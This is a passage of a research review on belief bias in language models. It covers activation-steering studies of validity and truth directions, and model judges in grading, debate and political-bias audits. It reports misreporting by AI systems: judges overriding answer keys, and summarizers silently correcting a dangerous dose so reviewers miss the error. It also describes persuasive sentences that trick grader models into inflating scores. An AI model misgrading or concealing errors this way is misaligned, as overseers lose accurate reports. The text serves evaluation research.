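### Directions for "valid" and "true"

Fine-tuning shows that changing a belief can change a rating, but not how the belief reaches the rating. Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for an answer inside the models whose content effects on syllogisms they had measured. A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, its internal state for a given word is a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, which can be pictured as a point in space. They compared the model's handling of validity and truth as follows:

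1. Ask the model whether each syllogism is valid, and record the activation just before it answers.
2. Average the activations for all the arguments it calls valid, and separately for all those it calls invalid.
3. Subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction that points from "invalid" toward "valid."
4. Repeat the process with single statements, such as "All evergreens are pines," asking whether each is true. This gives a direction from "false" toward "true."
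5. Compare the two directions.

The groups in step 2 follow the model's own answers, even when they are wrong, because the aim is to find out what the model treats as valid. In symbols, with μ for an average activation, the directions are:

**v** = μ(valid) − μ(invalid)

**p** = μ(true) − μ(false)

Their cosine similarity is

cos(**v**, **p**) = (**v** · **p**) / (|**v**| |**p**|)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two randomly chosen directions almost always have a similarity close to 0.

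For Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the similarity between the validity and truth directions was 0.53 to 0.64, or an angle of 50 to 58 degrees. (The paper's text gives the lower figure as 0.48.) Two other directions served as controls. One came from asking whether one term is broader or narrower than another, as "trees" is broader than "pines," and the other from asking whether a request is harmful or harmless. Their similarity to the validity direction was between −0.17 and 0.13.

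To test whether these directions affect the model's answers, Bertolazzi and colleagues used activation steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activation, or subtracting it, while the model runs. Adding **v** when the model was about to answer "invalid" usually made it answer "valid," but only when they added it in the later layers.

They then used each direction on the other task. Adding **p**, which came only from judgments about single statements, also turned "invalid" into "valid," and adding **v** turned "false" into "true." In nine of the ten models, this reversed more than 75 percent of the answers in at least one layer. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, it reversed about half.

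The size of the overlap helps explain why this works. If the two directions are equally long and their similarity is 0.6, adding **p** moves the activation 0.6 of the way from the average "invalid" argument to the average "valid" one. If the model changes its answer at about the halfway point, this shift is enough to reverse a typical verdict.

Models with closer directions also tended to have larger content effects. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, after accounting for whether the model reasoned first, a 0.1 increase in similarity went with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.10, so the relationship could be much weaker or stronger. There were only ten models from three families, so some other difference that goes along with closer directions could be causing the larger content effects.

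Chain of thought greatly reduces the content effect without making the validity and plausibility directions any less similar, so their similarity alone does not produce the bias. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, many arguments lay close to the boundary between "valid" and "invalid," where a small shift caused by plausibility could change the answer. After it reasoned, the arguments on either side were much farther apart, so the same shift would probably change fewer answers.

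Belief might also enter through separate parts of the model. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes earlier work that identified a circuit (a set of components that work together) for solving syllogisms. Other attention heads that carry belief biases can contaminate this circuit. The two accounts are compatible, because separate components could write their results in the same direction.

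### A direction for "yes"

The two directions might overlap only because the model is about to give a positive answer, "valid" or "true", in both cases. Adding **p** would then turn "invalid" into "valid" by making the model more likely to give positive answers in general, and the result would not show whether the model confuses truth with validity.

The controls only partly address this objection. The test of broader and narrower terms used the same nouns as the syllogisms, and both control tasks required choosing between two labels, so shared vocabulary and a two-way choice are not enough to produce the overlap. "Harmless" is also a somewhat approving answer, yet its direction was not close to the "valid" direction. But neither control task required judging whether something is correct, and "broader" is not a more affirmative answer than "narrower."

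Other research suggests that the shared direction represents something narrower than agreement in general. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared what happens inside open-weight models when they recognize a factual error and when they agree or disagree with a contested opinion. In the five models tested on opinions, both tasks relied on many of the same attention heads, but their directions were nearly perpendicular, with a similarity between −0.14 and 0.14. The directions should have been much more similar if models used a single one for every kind of agreement.

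There may still be a direction for judging that something is correct. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes to separate true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France," from false ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction they found when the model only read simple statements like this one was almost perpendicular to the one they found when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. But the directions from differently worded questions were very similar, even though one question called for "true" or "false" and another for "yes" or "no." Judging correctness therefore seems to produce its own direction, whatever words the model uses to answer.

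Bertolazzi and colleagues took both directions from prompts that asked for a judgment, so some of the overlap probably comes from the judging. The link with content effects is the best evidence that the rest of the overlap matters. If models merely represented positive verdicts alike, there would be no reason to expect more bias in models where the directions are closer. Researchers could test this more directly by asking "Is this argument invalid?", so that "yes" means the opposite of "valid." If **v** still pointed the same way relative to **p**, a preference for "yes" could not explain the overlap. They could also take the truth direction from statements that the model reads without any question.

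The steering results need similar caution, because a direction that changes answers as expected in one test may not represent the concept that researchers named it after. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026), a direction built to favor correct answers in Gemma-3-4B favored incorrect ones when the model already gave those more probability.

### Separating the two concepts

If the overlap causes content effects, separating the two concepts should reduce those effects. Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged the model's activations on the validity task, whatever the answer, and subtracted the corresponding average for the truth task. They then added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged validity without reasoning first.

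In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6 to 82.2 percent. The model made about as many mistakes as before, but they were spread more evenly between plausible and implausible conclusions. In Qwen3-14B, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.043 and accuracy reportedly rose from 86.5 to 96.7 percent. The paper's main table gives the same 96.7 percent for this model with chain of thought, so the figure may be a copying error. The researchers chose the layer that gave the best results, which probably makes the repair look somewhat better than it would on new arguments.

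This repair may work by making the model's state more typical of the validity task, rather than by separating validity from truth. The subtraction also captures differences in the two tasks' instructions and in whether the text has premises. Adding the result may therefore act as an internal reminder of what the question is, which would fit the task confusion that Nguyen and Salim described.

In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a different contrast. They ran eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 2,400 training syllogisms, averaged the activations that led to correct verdicts, and subtracted the average of those that led to wrong ones. They then added the resulting vector at various positive and negative strengths and reported the best result.

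A fixed strength helped six of the eight models but did nothing for Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B. When Valentino and colleagues looked more closely, they found that a negative strength generally made the models more accurate on valid arguments, while a positive strength made them more accurate on invalid ones. They therefore developed a conditional method, K-CAST, that chooses the sign separately for each argument:

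1. Store the activation for every training argument, along with whether the argument is valid.
2. For a new argument, find the stored activations most similar to its own.
3. If most of them belong to valid arguments, steer the model toward "valid." Otherwise, steer it toward "invalid."

The table shows results for six of the models answering without worked examples. Like the competition's measure, this content effect is in percentage points and includes any tendency to favor one answer.

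| Model | Steering | Accuracy (%) | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Fixed | 58.2 → 73.6 | 44.0 → 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed | 78.3 → 85.1 | 30.8 → 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Fixed | 85.0 → 83.3 | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Fixed | 88.9 → 89.9 | 5.4 → 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Conditional | 77.8 → 92.6 | 17.5 → 4.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Conditional | 85.3 → 85.3 | 7.1 → 5.2 |

The 15-point gain for Llama 3.2 3B is impressive. It shows that the model's activations contained information about validity that its answers did not reflect. It does not show that the model learned to ignore plausibility, because the conditional method determines whether a new argument is valid by comparing it with stored ones, then steers the model toward that answer. The training and test arguments also drew on the same list of logical forms, so the method may work less well on unfamiliar forms.

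The fixed vector may not represent logic either. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) shows that when a model's errors fall mostly on one of two labels, subtracting wrong answers from right ones yields a preference for a label rather than a feature of the reasoning. This fits the fixed vector, which improves accuracy on valid or invalid arguments depending on its sign and so may only shift the model's threshold for answering "valid."

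Steering also affected other tasks, most of all in Gemma 2 9B. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 8.6 percent in English and 12.3 percent in Chinese, compared with 2 to 4 percent for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On ProntoQA, which tests longer chains of deduction, Gemma's accuracy fell from 62.2 to 52.2 percent, while the other two models improved by about 3 to 4 points.

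Gemma's accuracy also fell from 92.0 to 85.6 percent on Rulebreakers, which tests whether a model detects when a conclusion follows by formal rules but the facts make it unacceptable. The test requires knowledge of the world, so steering a model to ignore content could be expected to lower its accuracy. Anyone using this steering would therefore want to apply it only to requests where truth should not matter.

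Users of the leading closed models cannot apply steering themselves, and neither team tested it on essays or summaries. Valentino and colleagues' vector would be hard to build for persuasiveness ratings because nobody can say which ratings are correct. Bertolazzi and colleagues' method needs only two sets of prompts. Researchers could take a model's average activation when it rates the rhetoric of essays, subtract its average when it judges whether essays are true, and test whether adding the difference narrows the gaps that instructions failed to close.

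## Models as graders and judges of other models

Developers use model judges, which are language models that grade other models' output, to do much of the checking of AI systems. They often base decisions about a model directly on a judge's verdict. If the judge's own beliefs influence that verdict, they can affect how developers train the model or whether they release it.

### How a leaked belief could reach a decision

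Suppose a developer tests reading comprehension with a novel in which astronauts see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. According to the answer key, they saw the Wall. If the judge marks this answer wrong because nobody could really see the Wall from there, it lowers the score of every model that read the novel correctly. If the developer then releases the highest-scoring model, that model may be one that ignored the novel.

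Judges' scores also serve as rewards in training. If a judge gives higher scores to claims it believes, the model being trained will learn to make those claims, even when the user asked for something else. The judge's mistake then affects the model's later conversations instead of a single test result. If that model is later used to grade others, it may pass the same belief on to them.

When two models debate, the supervisor accepts the judge's verdict or uses it as a training signal. If the judge favors the side it already agreed with, the supervisor receives the judge's own belief as the result of the debate.

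A summary affects the decision through the person who reads it. If a model summarizing an agent's log silently corrects a dangerous dose of medicine, the reviewer will approve the agent's work without learning of the mistake. Models made silent corrections of this kind in the summarization experiments, though not in agents' logs.

### Grading against an answer the judge disbelieves

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested grading against a key. They gave 13 judges from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families questions from four collections, each with its original reference answer and a false replacement. One question asks who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan, and the replacement is Bing Russell. The judge grades a sentence giving each answer against each reference, so the right verdicts are:

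| | Candidate answers "Shere Khan" | Candidate answers "Bing Russell" |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: Shere Khan | Correct | Incorrect |
| Reference: Bing Russell | Incorrect | Correct |

The judge doesn't need to know the book to get these right. It only has to compare two names.

Accuracy is the share of right verdicts in each row, over all questions. The measure of leakage, which Lee and colleagues call the reference-polarity accuracy gap, is the difference between the rows:

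Gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

A judge that always follows the reference has a gap of zero. In the random version of the test, the replacement was another answer of the same type from the same collection. In the plausible version, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer, such as the claim that Iceland consists of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. The researchers asked all 13 judges about these answers and kept only the ones every judge considered wrong, so they did not have to assume what the judges believed.

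The table shows results, in percent, for science questions with random replacements. The last two columns, calculated from the error rates for each pairing, show the percentage of answers the judges accepted when the reference was false. An ideal judge would score 100 in the first of these two columns and 0 in the second.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepted the matching false answer | Accepted the true answer |
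|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 8.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 76.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1 | 54.7 | 18.3 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 16.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 25.4 |

GPT-4o and Qwen-3-30B scored near chance and rejected about 85 percent of answers, as if an answer had to both match the reference and be true. The small reasoning model accepted most answers that met either condition. Qwen-2.5-72B scored below chance because it accepted the true answer more often than the one that matched the reference. If the reference answers in a test were false, GPT-4o would fail nearly every model, while the small reasoning model would pass nearly every model that gave either the reference answers or the true ones.

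Several results suggest that the gap grows with the judge's confidence. GPT-4o's gap on science questions was 48.7 points with random replacements but 22.0 with plausible ones. Across the judges, gaps were larger when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. They were small for facts that change quickly, such as who currently holds a title. That is reassuring, because when a correct key contradicts what a judge learned in training, the reason is often that the fact changed recently. However, random replacements are often absurd, and a judge might treat "Bing Russell" as a data-entry error rather than as an answer it disbelieves.

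Another test supports the explanation less well than Lee and colleagues suggest. They took questions that a judge had answered differently from the original reference and used the judge's own answer as the replacement. The gap nearly disappeared, which they attribute to the reference now agreeing with the judge. But the original reference contradicts the judge's answer, so a judge that always favored its own answer should have done worse with the original, making the gap negative. Perhaps the judges recognized the original answer as acceptable, particularly when the two were as close as "separationism" and "secularism." A judge can therefore give a different answer without disbelieving the reference, and perhaps only firm disbelief makes its grading much worse.

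### Whether more capable judges do better

Lee and colleagues conclude that increasing a judge's capacity does not solve the problem. Their evidence is mainly about model size and holds for models that answer without reasoning. On science questions, Qwen-3-30B had a slightly larger gap than Qwen-3-4B (49.3 versus 44.3 points).

The conclusion doesn't hold for capability more broadly. Among the reasoning versions of the same models, the larger one had a gap of 13.8 points and the smaller one 40.0. Size alone did not reduce the gap, and reasoning reduced it only a little for the small model, but the large reasoning model had a far smaller gap than either the large model without reasoning or the small model with it. GPT-5's gap was 2.3 points, and it was at most 2.8 on each of the four question collections with either kind of replacement.

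GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in so many ways that comparing them can't show which improvement mattered, and GPT-5 still accepted 8.2 percent of the true answers that contradicted the science key. But its results are hard to reconcile with calling this failure a fundamental limitation of current model judges. The newest model Lee and colleagues tested was GPT-5, released in 2025.

### Prompts that did not close the gap

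Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the grading prompt, all with GPT-4o. These are its gaps on science questions, in points:

| Prompt | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Told to rely only on the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Given worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Asked to reason first | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Asked to reason several times, then take a majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 |

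The direct instruction helped somewhat, but a similar one worked much better for GPT-4o's summaries. This may be because summarizing means reporting what a document states, while grading means judging whether an answer is "correct," which usually means "true." Asking whether the answer *matches* the reference might work better, though the study did not test that change on its own. The wording of the prompt does affect the results. With another established grading prompt, GPT-4o's gap on the same questions was 74.3 points.

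Reasoning narrowed the gap for plausible replacements but widened it for random ones. In the Mowgli example, GPT-4o wrote in its reasoning that the reference was wrong and that the right answer was Shere Khan, then marked as incorrect the candidate answer that matched the reference. The researchers read 50 cases like this, in which reasoning had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the model overrode the reference in all of them. Because they selected only such cases, the sample shows how the failure happens but not how often.

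This complicates the idea that reasoning helps whenever a series of steps determines the answer. Comparing two names has a clear-cut answer, but GPT-4o used the extra steps to work out its own answer to the question. The reasoning versions of Qwen, which learned to reason in training, did better than the non-reasoning versions. Asking a model to write out its thoughts evidently doesn't replace that training.

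### Judges with a prior belief in a debate

A model judging a debate usually has to decide which answer is right, not which side argued better. It may therefore use what it already knows, but the debate is useful only if the arguments can also change its verdict.

In a 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, debaters were more persuasive when defending positions they held, but the arguments often seemed to make little difference to the verdict. In the debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave 24 verdicts on each question. Although the debaters changed and argued both sides, the verdicts on a question agreed 84.5 percent of the time on average. If this figure is the share of verdicts for the side that won more often, coin flips would produce about 58 percent. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's own beliefs played a substantial role, though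 some positions may simply be easier to defend.

Those beliefs could also explain the main result. Models with similar training probably share many moral views, so debaters may have won with positions they held because the judge held them too. The experiment measured the debaters' beliefs but not the judge's, so it cannot rule this out.

Arguments against a debater's own view lost more often when Claude was the judge, although GPT-5-chat rated them more highly. Claude's beliefs may also explain this difference. Claude was choosing a position, so it could reject a well-made argument because it already disagreed with the conclusion, while GPT-5-chat was comparing how well two arguments were made.

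Model judges respond to arguments in harder cases. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* used 15 court cases on which the human judges had disagreed, and varied which model argued for each side. In all 20 set-ups tested as judges, the outcome depended partly on the advocate's skill. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time, depending on the judge. A lower figure isn't necessarily better, because a judge that can't tell strong arguments from weak ones would also seem hard to persuade.

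Two studies measured people's beliefs before the debate. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to judge factual claims about it. Debates between two copies of GPT-4o raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, and both groups improved by nearly the same amount. A single adviser, who argued for the right answer about half the time, left accuracy almost unchanged overall. But when judges were right at first and the adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49.3 percent of the judges' final answers were right.

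GPT-4o also served as a judge in that study and reached 69.8 percent accuracy after debates, about the same as people. When the researchers gave it personas modeled on the human participants, and the debaters knew those personas, its accuracy rose to 78.5 percent. Adopting a skeptic's persona is different from holding a skeptic's beliefs, so the persona result provides little evidence about how a model handles its own beliefs.

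In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded judges' answers before and after debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debates covered little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | *p* |
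|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |

The two models' results come from runs in which the researchers did not give them a starting belief. Claude's decline falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* below 0.05), so it could be due to chance. The title's contrast between people and models also needs some care, because people started below 50 percent, had far more room to improve, and were still less accurate after the debate than either model had been before it. Carro and colleagues also report that people's gains carried over to related questions, but that result was far from statistically significant.

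If Claude's decline is real, it suggests the opposite of belief leakage. The judge started out mostly right and gave up some correct answers after the debate. Using panels of judges did not reliably prevent this. In panels of copies of the same model, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected itself. In panels of different models, the opposite happened.

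### Judges of political even-handedness

AI companies use model judges to measure political bias in their products. A judge's own leaning could cause it to overstate or understate that bias. Suppose a model writes equally good essays for a Democratic and a Republican health policy. A left-leaning judge might rate the Republican essay lower and report a bias that isn't there. It might also miss a real bias against Republicans by accepting a thin essay as the best possible case for their policy.

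Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts that request the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether the two responses to each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It scored itself at 94 percent for even-handedness, compared with 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89 percent for GPT-5 and 66 percent for Llama 4.

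To check the judge, Anthropic had other models grade a sample of the responses. On even-handedness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 in 94 percent of cases and with GPT-5 in 92 percent. Human graders agreed in only 85 percent of cases in a similar exercise. The Claude and GPT-5 results differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. The two judges therefore applied the standard differently, which doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in politics.

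OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, written from five political perspectives on each of 100 topics. GPT-5 thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, scores the answers for five kinds of bias, including one-sided coverage and political opinions presented as the model's own. OpenAI checked the judge's scores against reference responses it wrote to illustrate its standard of objectivity. This tests whether the judge applies OpenAI's standard, but OpenAI does not describe a separate test of the judge's own political leaning. The judge did rate models as less objective on emotionally charged liberal questions than on charged conservative ones, which is not what one would expect from a left-leaning judge.

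Agreement between judges shows that a result doesn't depend on one model's quirks, but it can't reveal a leaning that the judges share. A shared leaning is plausible, because *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that all six models it tested leaned left on three different measures. However, the paper's title suggests that the models' guesses about who was asking may also have influenced their answers.

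*PoliticsBench* (2026) chose three judges with different political leanings, and they agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.84 to 0.91. It then had them score three control responses on a scale where positive scores mean left-leaning. The left-leaning response averaged 50.1 and the right-leaning one −62.3, but the balanced one averaged 15.5 instead of zero. The judges barely differed on the balanced response, so comparing their scores with each other would not have exposed the skew. However, this is limited evidence because it comes from a single response, which may itself have leaned slightly left.

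Researchers can also hide the information that might trigger a bias. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which examines how models treat countries in international conflicts, used Claude as its judge and repeated the scoring with country names masked, which made little difference. The study also used a second judge from another company and had two people grade 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. Masking works less well for domestic politics, because an essay's position on abortion is clear even without a party's name.

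Another approach is to interpret only changes in scores, not their absolute values. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) used three judges to measure how far a model's political stance shifts when users reveal their identity or opinions. They assume that any bias in the judges stays about the same across conditions and therefore cancels out. This assumption is reasonable but can fail, as Yue's false trend in toxicity showed. The judges' scores also correlated at 0.91 or higher for baseline stances, but only at 0.38 to 0.76 for shifts when users revealed both their identity and an opinion.

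A more direct test would give the judge a strong essay for one party and a weak essay for the other, then reverse which party gets the strong essay. An unbiased judge should report the same amount of imbalance both times.

### When persuasive wording raises the score

Persuasive wording can raise models' scores for wrong answers, just as confident wording raised their ratings of scientific papers. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models score incorrect solutions to math problems from 0 to 5, with and without an added persuasive sentence. Sentences claiming that the solution matched the judge's past assessments raised scores the most. On one set of competition problems, they raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score from 3.88 to 4.19, or 8 percent. GPT-4o was the most resistant, but its scores still rose by up to 4.2 percent.

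These increases are small next to the scores the judges gave without any persuasion. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, averaged about 3.5 out of 5 on most of the problem sets, although every solution contained an error. Some partial credit may be fair, but a judge this generous would be a poor source of rewards even without persuasion. All of these models are now old, and the study included no leading reasoning models.

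### Whether a grader should use what it knows

There is a serious case for letting judges use their own knowledge when they grade. Answer keys contain mistakes, as the training data for the syllogism competition did. A judge that applies a wrong key will penalize correct answers, and if its scores are used as rewards, the model being trained will learn to repeat the mistake. The debate results raise the same concern, because a judge that starts out right can lose accuracy by deferring to someone else's argument.

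Lee and colleagues reply that a judge's job in this kind of grading is to apply the reference, whatever the judge believes. Their reply settles what the instruction means, but not whether it is wise. They do not estimate how often real references are wrong, which is needed to compare the two kinds of harm.

Their results show that most of the judges did not use their knowledge helpfully. GPT-4o rejected the true answer about 85 percent of the time, along with the false one, whereas a judge correcting a bad key would have accepted the true answer. The developer would see only a low score, with no sign that the key was wrong. Qwen-2.5-72B came closer to correcting the key, but it still accepted almost half of the false answers.

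Overriding the key also assumes that the judge's answer is more likely to be correct. GPT-5's answer differed from the key on 100 of 1,000 science questions and 351 of 1,000 general knowledge questions. Some of these differences must be errors in the key, and others are probably different wordings of the same answer. But if GPT-5 always graded by its own answer, about a third of the general knowledge test would measure agreement with GPT-5. The risk is greatest when the judge and the model it grades learned the same misconception from similar training data, because the key may then be the only way to catch it.

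The judge could instead grade strictly against the reference and separately flag any reference it believes is wrong. If it flagged 100 science questions out of 1,000, a person could check those and correct the key before anyone used the scores. Asking for the flags in a separate conversation would probably be safer, since GPT-4o did worse with absurd references when it could discuss them. Lee and colleagues did not test this arrangement. They suggest fine-tuning judges on examples where the right verdict contradicts what the model believes, which might make judges follow the key more reliably but would not help find mistakes in the key.
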